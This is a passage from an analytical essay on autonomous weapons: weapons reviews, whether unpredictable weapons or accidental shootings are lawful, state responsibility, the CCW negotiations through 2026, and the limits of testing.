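Major General Cathcart, another speaker at Sanremo, gave the example of a powerful loudspeaker that crews use to hail distant ships. It can burst eardrums at close range, so his side allowed it for hailing but forbade its use as a means of force.

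None of the three questions covers whether a weapon could start a war. The armed boats' machine guns do not cause unnecessary suffering in the legal sense, and no treaty specifically bans armed boats. A reviewer might well object that the software could mistake a fishing boat for an attacker. If the engineers fixed this so that the boats made mistakes only about other states' armed vessels, the boats might pass all three questions, although a single mistake could still lead to fighting between the two countries. Any decision to stop the boats because of that risk would have to come from another part of the process.

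### The extra reviews under Directive 3000.09

Every American weapon goes through a wider acquisition process, which Meier divided into five phases. Officials consider safety in each phase, from deciding whether the armed forces need the weapon through engineering, production and support in service. If a weapon has functions that are critical to safety, boards of experts also compare it with government and industry standards.

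The original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, as Meier described it, required some autonomous weapons to pass two further reviews by senior officials. The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023.

The earlier review took place before formal development. The officials had to make sure that the design would let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that the weapon would break off an engagement or seek input when the directive required it. The design also had to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements or loss of control, so the officials looked at the weapon's safeties, its protection against tampering and the security of its information systems.

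They also needed a testing plan that included verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it suits its actual purpose. Operational tests had to use realistic conditions, including actions an adversary might take, and testing had to be more rigorous when an unintended engagement could have worse consequences. A lawyer then wrote a preliminary legal review.

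The officials met again just before fielding. They checked that the developers had met the design requirements and that the tests had properly assessed the weapon's performance, reliability and suitability. They also looked at the controls, tactics and training, because operators had to understand the capabilities and limits of the autonomous functions. After a further legal review, the armed forces could field the weapon.

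This process could catch much of what goes wrong at the shoal. A good tester would jam the boats' radios and send a noisy launch towards them at thirty knots. If the testers also thought to add rescuers, they would see the boats fire again. The rule about matching tests to consequences also covers the danger of war, at least indirectly, because a mistaken shot in disputed waters could do far more harm than one on a firing range.

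Reviewers might not foresee how a weapon will be used. Moyes complained at Sanremo that reviews tend to consider hypothetical uses, while the real pattern of harm appears only after a weapon enters service. He recalled a government that told its parliament it had carefully weighed the military value of cluster munitions against the risk to civilians, but had gathered no data on civilian harm in places where it had used them. Meier replied that American reviewers do re-examine a weapon if a modification changes its function. But an unmodified boat can become more dangerous if the navy sends it somewhere else.

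### Why nobody could name a rejected weapon

The Sanremo audience asked whether a review had ever caused a state to modify or abandon a weapon. Meier named no such case. He said that lawyers would be doing their clients a disservice if they found a weapon unlawful only after the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Lawyers, engineers and officers therefore work together from early on and try to resolve problems before then. Cathcart agreed that the goal is to avoid ever reaching a rejection.

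Consulting reviewers early in a weapon's design is reasonable and should lead to few rejections. But rejections would also be rare if reviewers found it hard to say no to an expensive project, so an outsider can't tell from the lack of rejections whether the reviews work. A list of designs that reviewers had changed, with the reasons, would be better evidence, but Moyes said that governments will not make these reviews transparent.

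The process Meier described is also American. Article 36 (2016) counted six states that, by April 2016, had given even a short outline of their weapons reviews in the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) describes legal reviews as a critical way to stop unlawful autonomous weapons, or to restrict those that cannot predictably comply with the law, but notes that few states conduct such reviews and that no standard method exists.

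The American government wanted to improve weapons reviews. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) proposed a legally non-binding document of best practices that states could consult for any advanced weapon, covering the policy, technical, legal and operational sides of a review. But a prediction about war has to cover both navies at the shoal, and even if one had followed the document exactly, the other might have had no meaningful review.

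### What commanders want

Apart from any legal argument, militaries have a self-interested reason to reject unpredictable weapons. An erratic weapon may kill its own side's soldiers, waste ammunition on worthless targets or reveal an ambush. Officers cannot rely on it when they plan. If it starts an unwanted war, the country that fielded it suffers too. Meier told the Sanremo meeting that the United States owes its commanders confidence in the legality of their weapons. He also thought that better weapon performance serves both military effectiveness and humanitarian interests, citing homing munitions that hit their targets with less risk to bystanders.

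The philosopher Phillips (2021) makes a political version of the argument in *The Automation of Authority*. He expects large, stable democracies to be the states able to develop autonomous weapons, and he thinks their abundant oversight and "immense" bureaucracy will guard against rash use. His expectation about which states will develop these weapons already looks dated, given Russia's use of the V2U in Ukraine. Bureaucracy also may not make people careful about the right things, since officials could spend years on paperwork without considering, for example, rescue boats.

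Self-interest is most likely to make militaries reject a weapon that fails often. Soldiers soon abandon a rifle that jams every day. But an officer who commands the ten boats for six months oversees about 1,800 boat-days. At the earlier rate of one mistaken attack per 10,000 boat-days, the chance of seeing even one is about 16 percent. About five in six such officers would see none, and they would probably recommend the boats to their successors.

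Officers also compare a weapon with the alternative. If an enemy can jam every radio link, the choice may be between a boat that fires by itself and one that cannot defend itself. By 2015, the need for speed had led at least 30 countries to deploy defences with supervised autonomous modes, Defense One reported. A commander under missile attack might sensibly accept a somewhat unpredictable gun if the ship would otherwise very likely be hit.

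Finally, the people who benefit from a weapon may not be the ones harmed by its mistakes. The boats protect their own navy's sailors every day. If they fire on the neighbour, its coastguards may die first, and then perhaps civilians on both sides. A government ought to consider all of these people, but an officer ordered to hold the shoal with few casualties has less reason to.

### Built, approved or used

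"Such weapons will not be fielded" can mean that nobody will build them, that nobody will approve them or that nobody will use them. Meier's evidence is much more relevant to some of these claims than to others.

The argument that militaries will not field unpredictable weapons gives almost no support to the claim that nobody will build them. The American directive on autonomous weapons did not prohibit development, and engineers often have to build a prototype to learn whether it behaves unpredictably. A dangerous prototype could therefore exist even if every review went perfectly. In a crisis, a government may field a prototype that it would not have approved in peacetime.

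The reviews most directly affect whether a weapon is approved. But officials approve a weapon for a described use, and Meier's own test at Sanremo was that it should be "sufficiently" predictable and reliable. Officials can decide in good faith that a small remaining risk is worth taking. They can also miss flaws. Suppose they examine 100 designs, ten of which have a hidden flaw that could start a fight, and they catch eight. They then approve 90 sound designs and two flawed ones. Each approved design has only about a 2 percent chance of being flawed, but the armed forces still have two flawed designs.

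Approval does not fully determine whether or how commanders use a weapon. A cautious commander may leave an approved weapon unused. Another may take boats approved for use in a harbour and send them to the shoal. Cathcart described troops as very inventive, and said that they need permission and a new review before they use a standard weapon in a new way. That rule helps if people recognise that a use is new, but moving a patrol boat from one stretch of water to another may look routine.

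The premises therefore support only a narrower prediction, that a state with good reviews is unlikely to field a weapon it *knows* is likely to start a conflict. This is probably true, and it is enough to dismiss some of the cruder fears, such as a navy knowingly buying boats that shoot at random. But a state could still field a weapon that has passed its tests despite a rare fault or an unexamined setting, and Scharre's argument about operational risk was mostly about weapons of that kind.

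### Patriot, Aegis and the word "autonomous"

In his 2016 statement, Meier told the CCW that the talks were about future weapons. He said that existing defensive systems such as Patriot and the warship-based Aegis "are not 'lethal autonomous weapons.'" He also excluded remotely piloted aircraft and homing munitions such as torpedoes.

There was a diplomatic reason for this. The CCW's mandate referred to "emerging technologies", and the United States did not want a debate about future machines to become one about equipment that protected its ships and bases. But both systems have supervised autonomous modes, which the Pentagon's own definition covers.

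Excluding weapons already in service makes the prediction much harder to test, because no past accident can count as evidence against it. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, for instance, were not lethal autonomous weapons under this definition. If officials kept excluding whatever was already in service, every new weapon would leave the category on the day it was fielded, and the prediction would be true by definition.

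The exclusion also removes the best evidence for the prediction. At Sanremo, Meier himself cited Aegis as a system that had used autonomy with some effect under human supervision. Defenders of the prediction can reasonably argue that decades of service with such weapons show that states choose the weapons' tasks carefully. But if they rely on that record, they also have to count the weapons' failures.

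American policy also treated supervised defences more leniently. According to the U.S. Delegation, the armed forces did not need higher-level approval to use supervised autonomous weapons against sudden or massed attacks on crewed ships, vehicles and bases, provided the weapons did not select people as targets. They still went through the ordinary legal and safety reviews. The exemption made some sense because these weapons have a narrow task and an operator watches them. But it meant that the strictest part of the process did not cover the autonomous weapons that armed forces used most.

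### MacIntosh and the justified gamble

Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, defends autonomous weapons without assuming that they will always work as intended. In *Fire and Forget* (2021), he imagines a commander with morally good aims who chooses the action with the highest expected moral utility. The commander evaluates each action by multiplying the moral value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

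Commanders already delegate life-and-death decisions to subordinates without knowing exactly whom the subordinates will kill, or when. MacIntosh thinks that commanders are arguably to blame if they deliberately give power to a soldier they know is likely to commit an atrocity, or to a machine that is highly unpredictable because of the state of its design. But they may be justified in relying on a soldier who *might* lose his mind, or a machine that *might* have a disastrous flaw, if they think the odds of disaster are very small relative to the expected moral gain.

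Let *G* be the gain if all goes well, compared with the best alternative to using the machine, *L* the loss if it goes badly, and *p* the probability that it goes badly. Using the machine has positive expected value if

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* > 0, which means *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose a weapon would save ten lives compared with the best alternative. If the disaster is a stray attack that kills ninety people, the formula allows any probability below one in ten. If the disaster is a war that kills 100,000, the probability has to be below about one in 10,000. MacIntosh expects the commander to consider the laws of war as well as the formula.

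How safe a weapon must be therefore depends greatly on whether the fighting has already begun. Phillips distinguishes weapons that commanders send out during a war from weapons that a state deploys beforehand and leaves to decide when to attack. A stray shot during a war may kill some people and change little else. The armed boats at the shoal could start a war, so they would have to be far safer.

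MacIntosh adds that a commander should stay alert to new facts. If many more people are going to die than she predicted, she has a reason to recall the weapon. He does not conclude that every weapon needs a recall button, because an enemy could use the radio link to take control of the weapon. He thinks the mistake with landmines was laying them without a plan for switching them off after the war.

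The argument's weak point is the estimate of *p*. MacIntosh's commander acts on the best information available, which may be very poor for a rare failure. The NASA engineers and managers who disagreed about the shuttle would have reached opposite conclusions about whether it met a limit of one in 10,000. The commander's hopes may also affect the estimate, since the gain is usually easier to picture than the disaster.

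MacIntosh's defence, which concerns what commanders may do, is in some tension with the argument built on Meier's statements, which concerns what armed forces will do. An officer who accepts MacIntosh's reasoning has grounds to field a weapon with a small chance of starting a war if the gain is large enough.

These small chances add up over many launches. Suppose each launch of the weapon has a one in 20,000 chance of starting the war that kills 100,000 people. That is half the limit, so each launch saves about five lives on average after subtracting the expected deaths from war. MacIntosh's rule could therefore justify every launch, but over 20,000 launches, the chance of at least one such war is about 63 percent.

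## Whether unpredictability makes a weapon, or the fighting it starts, unlawful

MacIntosh's commander may accept a small chance of disaster if the expected gain is large enough. The ethicist Wendell Wallach is stricter. He writes in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Communications of the ACM) that for states bound by the laws of war, any violation must override calculations of benefit. But a malfunction that kills civilians is not automatically a violation, and a launch can be unlawful even if the weapon happens to hit the right target.

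### What an attacker has to foresee

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military from civilian targets, keep expected civilian harm proportionate to the military gain, and take precautions. These precautions include verifying the target as far as feasible, choosing methods that spare civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Additional Protocol I also bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the treaty requires. The German V-2 rocket of 1944 is a standard example, because its crews could aim it at London but not at a particular factory there.

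None of these rules mentions predictability, but an attacker needs to predict a weapon's effects to some degree to follow them. Proportionality depends on the harm expected before the attack, whatever happens later. Suppose an officer wants to send a radar-hunting munition over an area with ten enemy radars, nine on empty hills and one beside a school. If she knows where the radars are, she can exclude the school from the search area and launch. If she does not know where they are, or whether the munition will stay inside the search area, she cannot estimate the civilian harm to weigh against the military gain. Her launch could then be unlawful even if the munition hits a radar on a hill and hurts no civilians.

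### The case for prohibiting unpredictable weapons

In its 2021 position, the ICRC recommended that states expressly prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. At the CCW's review conference that December, the ICRC (2021) urged states to achieve "tangible results" towards binding rules within a year. States did not do so, and in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president renewed their joint call for such rules "with even greater urgency", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

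One proposal would prohibit both autonomous weapons that target people and unpredictable weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes an unpredictable weapon as one whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force, "either by design or during use." A munition that keeps learning in flight might be unpredictable by design, while an ordinary radar-hunting munition could be unpredictable during use if its operators sent it over a city whose radars they had not mapped.

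The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* raises the concern that users will probably not know who or what an unpredictable autonomous weapon will strike. But by the ICRC's own definition, this is true of nearly every autonomous weapon, including ones it would restrict but not prohibit. The prohibition therefore needs a threshold, and the word "sufficiently" in it does not set one.

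Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* made a broader objection, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to meet legal standards and that states should ban them all. That argument is more about the limits of software than about whether users can foresee what a weapon will do. A gun that reliably fired at every moving person would be predictable, but using it in a busy street would still be unlawful. In the CCW talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) later supported a draft that combined prohibitions with regulations, and it asked states to keep the draft's paragraph on the role of humans.

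Wallach's argument is more directly about unpredictability. He treats predictability as a matter of degree that one could in theory express as a probability. He expects even autonomous weapons that seem to pose little risk to kill civilians occasionally, and sometimes to start or worsen a conflict. Since risk is probability multiplied by consequences, it grows with the power of the munition even if the chance of error stays the same. An error with a one in 10,000 chance of happening has an expected toll of 0.0005 deaths per use if it kills five people, and 50 deaths per use if it sets off a nuclear warhead that kills 500,000.

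Wallach would therefore prohibit autonomous ballistic missiles and autonomous submarines capable of launching nuclear warheads. He also calls it foolhardy to deploy systems that can alter their own programming. He would allow exceptions, such as defences that shoot down incoming missiles, but a state seeking an exception would have to show that it can control the weapon.

This is a good argument for caution with powerful weapons, but a weaker one for the claim that existing law forbids them. The laws of war do not forbid every attack that kills civilians, and ordinary bombs also miss. Wallach himself wants national leaders to declare that autonomous weapons violate existing law, which suggests the law is not clear enough without a declaration.

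One of Wallach's examples also shows that predicting the machine better would not be enough. A walking robot sets out with explosives for the coordinates of a military outpost. While it is on its way, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital for injured civilians. The robot goes exactly where its users expected and blows up the hospital. Wallach proposes a last-minute inspection before anything explodes. He admits that this brings his ban close to campaigns against cruise missiles, which commanders can do little to redirect after launch. He also admits that states will demand a definition that excludes their existing weapons.

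### The weapon and the setting

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, wrote *Out of the Loop* (2013) in response to Human Rights Watch. They accepted that existing customary law would prohibit some conceivable autonomous weapons outright, while others would be unlawful only if used in the wrong way. They argued that a blanket ban would therefore forbid lawful uses too, and might deprive states of weapons that would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

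They also pointed out that someone has to program every system with parameters, and someone has to decide to use it in a particular battlespace. Lawyers can judge those decisions even if nobody chose the individual target.

Using a munition that cannot tell a military radar from a weather radar would probably be unlawful near a civilian airport, but it might be lawful in a desert where every radar belongs to the enemy's army. If the munition's software instead picked targets at random from everything it detected, it would be hard to find a setting where using it would be lawful. The armed boats fall between these two cases, since using them might be lawful in the fenced harbour but not at the shoal.

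This reply is mostly right about the law, but it depends on users knowing both the setting and how the weapon will behave there. Schmitt and Thurnher's own reasons why militaries want autonomy make that harder to assume. They expected the United States to stop keeping a person in lethal targeting decisions because crews are large (by one estimate they cite, a single Predator drone needs at least 55 people), enemies can jam radio links, and combat may become too fast for people. In a fast battle with the radios jammed, users would have the least chance to notice that the setting had changed.

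Their argument that a ban was premature is also out of date. They reasoned that no fully autonomous weapon had moved beyond the design stage. In the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), the legal researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier.

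### Who answers for an unforeseeable malfunction

Suppose a state tests a munition thoroughly and confines it to a sensible area. An officer launches it at a radar, but a fault that nobody could have foreseen sends it into a bus. Prosecutors would probably have no case against anyone. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge, and the officer meant to hit the radar. Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to control subordinates who commit crimes, but a machine cannot commit a crime. The officer's legal position would be much worse if she had known about the fault and launched anyway.

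The state is more likely to be held responsible. Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations. But compensation for the family of someone killed on the bus would still depend on there having been a violation. The rule of distinction forbids directing an attack at civilians, and nobody directed the munition at the bus. If the testing and precautions were adequate, the state may have broken no rule. The treaty would then require no compensation, although the government could still pay voluntarily.

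States have accepted a stricter rule for satellites. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if no one was careless. Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should answer for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even when no individual is criminally to blame. Applying the satellite rule to autonomous weapons would go further and cover the bus case. It would also give the state a financial reason to look for faults its reviewers had missed.

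*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December draft from the CCW's expert group, states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", requires states to ensure individual accountability, and asks for clear displays and training to reduce unintended engagements. It does not make anyone liable for a fault that no one is to blame for. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that current proposals leave a gap in accountability when a weapon operates without a link to its operator.

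The accountability gap is narrower for some weapons than for others. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the Bakhmut swarm, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. Anyone who launches a weapon with that expectation could hardly claim to be surprised if civilians were inside the area. It is much harder to hold someone to account if the weapon leaves the area when nobody had reason to think it would.

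### An attack nobody ordered

If the armed boats at the shoal fire on a neighbour's coastguard in peacetime, the state that owns them does not escape responsibility because no official ordered the attack, though it will probably offer that defence. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

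Attribution is fairly easy here. Under the articles, a navy's conduct is its state's conduct, even when a sailor exceeds his authority or disobeys instructions, provided he acts in an official capacity. Sailors acted in that capacity when they armed the patrol boats, sent them to the shoal and gave them permission to fire. Attribution can therefore rest on the sailors' conduct, although the boats' software is not itself an "organ" of the state, because the articles were written for people and institutions.

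Breach is harder to determine, because under the articles, whether fault matters depends on the rule in question. The UN Charter forbids the use of force between states but doesn't specify whether the force has to be intentional. Olivier Corten, in *The Law against War*, holds that the prohibition covers only force that a state intends to use against another state. On that view, a purely accidental shooting may violate the neighbour's other rights without breaching the ban on force. If intention is irrelevant, the shooting could breach the ban as soon as the first rounds hit.

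The owner might also plead *force majeure*, which excuses a state if an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply. But the plea fails if the state caused the situation or assumed the risk of it. A navy that calculated a small chance of a mistaken attack and deployed the boats anyway would find it hard to deny that it had assumed the risk, even if MacIntosh would consider the gamble justified.

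If the owner is responsible, it must stop the violation and repair the harm, for example by switching off the boats, apologising and paying the victims. The owner's responsibility for the shooting does not by itself entitle the neighbour to shoot back.

### Frontier incident or armed attack

The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs." In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, and said that an operation's scale and effects separate an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident." The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission later held that local border clashes between small infantry units were not armed attacks, even if people died.

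One burst at one coastguard launch therefore looks like a frontier incident. Five shootings in three places within twenty minutes are harder to classify. In the *Nicaragua* case, the court also considered incursions from Nicaragua into Honduras and Costa Rica. It said that it knew too little about their circumstances and possible motivations to decide whether they amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed attack. Small incidents might thus together amount to an armed attack, and the reason for them might matter. A fault copied across ten boats would produce a series of incidents that could qualify by its scale, but its cause would weigh against calling it an armed attack.

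The court came closer to autonomous weapons in the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), between Iran and the United States. A missile had struck an American-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters. The court observed that the missile, fired from over 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at that ship and was programmed only to hit some target in those waters. It counted this against the American claim of self-defence. A state that used an autonomous weapon could make the same argument after almost any attack, since its officers rarely choose the particular target. That would be a bad result, because a state could weaken its victims' right to defend themselves by using software to select targets.

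The court did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could justify self-defence. The United States goes further and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify it. If the neighbour shares the American view and the boats' owner shares the court's, the neighbour may consider its counterattack lawful while the owner considers it aggression.

Even after an armed attack, self-defence has to be necessary and proportionate. The neighbour could easily justify sinking boats that are still firing, but it would have a much weaker case for bombing their base after the owner had switched the boats off and explained the fault. The owner therefore has a legal reason to do both quickly.

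### Mistakes on both sides

The shootings at the shoal involve a mistake of fact, because the boats' software classed a harmless approach as an attack. Many systems of criminal law excuse a person who honestly and reasonably, but mistakenly, believed he was defending himself. After Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner that its air defences had mistaken for a missile, Marko Milanovic's *Mistakes of Fact When Using Lethal Force in International Law* (2020) examined whether states have a similar excuse.

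In the *Oil Platforms* judgment, the court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and left states no room for discretion. On a strict reading, the boats' owner cannot claim self-defence against an attack that never took place, even if the mistake was reasonable.

An excuse based on reasonable belief is also hard to apply to autonomous weapons, because software has no belief that a court could call honest. Judges would have to ask whether the programmers and commanders had good reason to trust the speed threshold and the recorded warning when they decided to rely on them, perhaps a year before the shooting and without knowing about the coastguard's noisy engines.

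The neighbour may make a mistake too, by believing that someone ordered the fire on its boats and that more attacks will follow. If an armed attack requires intent, the neighbour could strike back in good faith and still have no right of self-defence. A government under fire can rarely wait for an investigation, so its response may be unlawful because of facts it had no way to know.

It is also uncertain whether the first shots would bring the laws of war into effect. The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention says that a mistake, or an individual's unauthorised act that the state does not endorse, is not an armed conflict. If the weapon's owner disowned the shooting at once, it might still be governed by peacetime rules such as human rights law and the law of the sea, which are generally stricter about killing.

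### Whether a machine can have authority for war

In just-war theory, the principle of proper authority reserves the decision to start a war for a state or another political community. Phillips doubts that an autonomous weapon can satisfy this principle. He argues that if no person takes part in the decision to open hostilities, it becomes uncertain who is responsible for them.

Phillips has in mind wars between states and armed groups, in which forces increasingly rely on surveillance of individuals. American forces collected biometric data on more than 1.1 million people in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2011, about one in six men of fighting age. In Phillips's example, a state that is not yet fighting has deployed an unsupervised autonomous system, part of which monitors potential threats. When this system attacks, its software has in effect determined when hostilities begin.

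An obvious reply is that the state authorised the system beforehand. Governments already delegate this way. A frigate's captain may have standing orders to return fire without calling the capital, and nobody thinks the captain has usurped the power to make war. A parliament could likewise approve an attack under stated conditions and leave the machine only to detect when they are met.

The reply works well for narrow conditions, such as a missile about to hit a ship, but is less convincing for a system that watches whole populations for threats. Just-war theory also requires that war be a last resort with some chance of success, and both depend on circumstances at the time. A captain may notice that peace talks opened that morning, but a program will take the talks into account only if someone thought to include such events.

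The system in Phillips's example works as designed, and a malfunction is a harder case. The navy authorised its boats to fire at attackers, not at rescuers, so its prior approval cannot cover the later shootings. But it would be odd to call a misread radar track a decision to go to war. The owner's government has to make that decision afterwards, when it either disowns the shooting or stands by it. If it stands by it, a proper authority has chosen the war, though the neighbour's aircraft may already be on their way by then.

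This is mainly a moral argument, because the UN Charter does not say which official or institution must decide on self-defence. National constitutions often do, so a weapon that started hostilities without the approval they require could raise a problem under domestic law even if the state had a good case under international law.

### Roff's proportionality argument

Phillips rejects a more sweeping argument by the political scientist Heather Roff, that a state cannot fight even a clearly defensive war proportionately if it plans to use lethal autonomous weapons. Roff means proportionality in the decision to go to war, which requires weighing the harms of the whole war against its good. Following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, she counts every foreseeable harm but only the goods connected with the just cause. For example, she would count a war's damage to the economy but not any economic revival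 it brought about.

If an aggressor attacks a state that has put autonomous weapons on its front line, the first losses are machines. Roff argues that damage to property does not justify a lethal response. Phillips answers that the defender is also protecting its territory, which matters whether people or machines guard the border. This seems right, because the aggressor would still be invading the state even if it met only robots.

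Roff expects this answer and turns to what happens after the first round of fighting. She thinks autonomous weapons would create resentment and make peace harder to reach, as she believes American drones did in Iraq, Pakistan and Yemen. She also thinks other states would acquire them, and that war would become more common because it would be easier to wage.

Phillips replies that any great advantage can make the weaker side resentful, whether it comes from numbers, terrain or technology, and that justice does not require a state to appease a wrongful attacker. On the arms race, he borrows MacIntosh's point that states rush into war because they fail to picture the consequences or lack policy restraints. A state that treated war as a last resort would not fight more often just because fighting had become easier.

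Phillips's answer on resentment is stronger than his answer on the arms race, which assumes that states respect the principle of last resort. Roff's worry is about how states will actually behave. Wallach shares that worry and expects some governments to start wars if they think they can win without losing troops.

Neither side of this exchange gives much weight to accidents, although Hurka's way of counting harms can easily include them. A government using the weapon with a one in 20,000 chance per launch of starting a major war would have to add five expected deaths to the harms of every launch. That addition alone would not support Roff's claim that every defensive war would be disproportionate, but it could rule out using the weapon for small gains.

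### The CCW texts of 2025 and 2026

In 2023 the CCW's member states asked their expert group to formulate elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, over 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, 2026, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*).

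The December 2025 version came close to Schmitt and Thurnher's distinction between the weapon and its use. It prohibited using inherently indiscriminate autonomous weapons in all circumstances. It separately prohibited using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require in the circumstances. The second prohibition therefore required users to be able to foresee the effects of a particular attack, which is less demanding than foreseeing everything the weapon might ever do.

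The draft also listed measures that states should take to meet the test. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, and that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. But the draft used the word "should" for these measures, so a state could have treated them as advice.

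By July 2026 the draft was more explicit about predictability. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 32 kept the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit, and paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC considered that the two paragraphs together put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

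It still called for further rules, including one that would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers, which may be a lawful target when the weapon's users plan the attack but no longer one when the weapon strikes. A tank's legal status is much less likely to change in that time.

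The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record just before the adoption that paragraph 32 and the other mandatory passages reflected only existing obligations, and applied to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Under Turkey's reading, paragraph 32 would give states no new duty to make their weapons predictable.

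The report's description of an autonomous weapon covers any "combination" of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that a network may use different sensors and programs to find, check and strike each target. It may therefore be impossible to say beforehand which combination will be the weapon, which makes the weapon's behaviour hard to predict.

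Supporters of a treaty disagreed about the report's value. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it heavily watered down. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, judged that it did not fully reflect the progress made but was enough to begin negotiations.

Those negotiations did not begin. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, under rules that let any state block a decision. A clear majority had supported a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, Løvold reports. By about two in the morning on the last day, the proposal had shrunk to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. Supporters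 of a ban on unpredictable weapons therefore lost the wording that most clearly pointed towards one.

The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. States will decide only at the end whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already governs these weapons. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

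Even if it were binding, the December 2025 draft would do little about the first shootings at the shoal. Its ban follows the laws of war, which may not yet apply at that point, and it requires states to investigate incidents internally but not to tell a neighbouring state what went wrong.

Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Wallach mentions a precedent. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, a separate process produced the Mine Ban Treaty, which 162 countries had joined by the time he wrote. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and if they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind some of the states most likely to use such weapons.

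## Whether testing can show in advance how a weapon will behave

Meier's case depends first on the premise that people can foresee what a weapon will do in its planned uses. The CCW drafts that would ban attacks with unforeseeable effects rely on the same premise. Much of this foresight has to come from testing. Tests are good at finding common failures in conditions the testers thought to try, but much worse at ruling out rare failures, especially once an enemy is involved.

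### From the requirement to the battlefield

Testing starts with a measurable requirement. For a radar-hunting munition, officials might require it to find 95 percent of the enemy radars in its search area. That requirement alone would be dangerous, because developers could meet it by making the munition classify objects as radars on weaker evidence. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a chemical-weapons detector whose contractor earns a bonus for detecting attacks. The contractor then penalises missed attacks so heavily in training that false alarms may make the detector useless. When a munition makes the same kind of error, it attacks the wrong target, so its requirement must also limit false alarms.

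If the munition uses a learned classifier, the developers train it on one set of pictures, tune it on another and measure its performance on a third. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires a fourth set that testers withhold from the developers. This set shares no pictures with the others and includes both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. If the developers could see it, they might tune the classifier to pass the test, even unintentionally.

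Testers can then fly the munition through thousands of simulated missions. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees the final testing of major weapons, relies on simulations because live trials of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible." But DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for continually checking simulations against physical tests. A simulated radar vehicle, for example, may lack the mud and camouflage netting of a real one.

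On a test range, engineers fly the actual munition against real or imitation radars. In later operational tests, troops use the weapon under realistic conditions. The manual also requires testers to examine whether users can predict what the system will do and react when it does something unexpected. Testers should discover at this stage if an operator misunderstands the "hold" command.

Testing continues after the weapon enters service. The programme's managers have to decide beforehand what will trigger new tests. Testers also help watch for "data drift", which occurs when inputs in the field stop resembling those in the tests. If the weapon starts to misbehave, its users may be able to switch it off or go back to an earlier version of the software.

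### Thirty thousand clean trials

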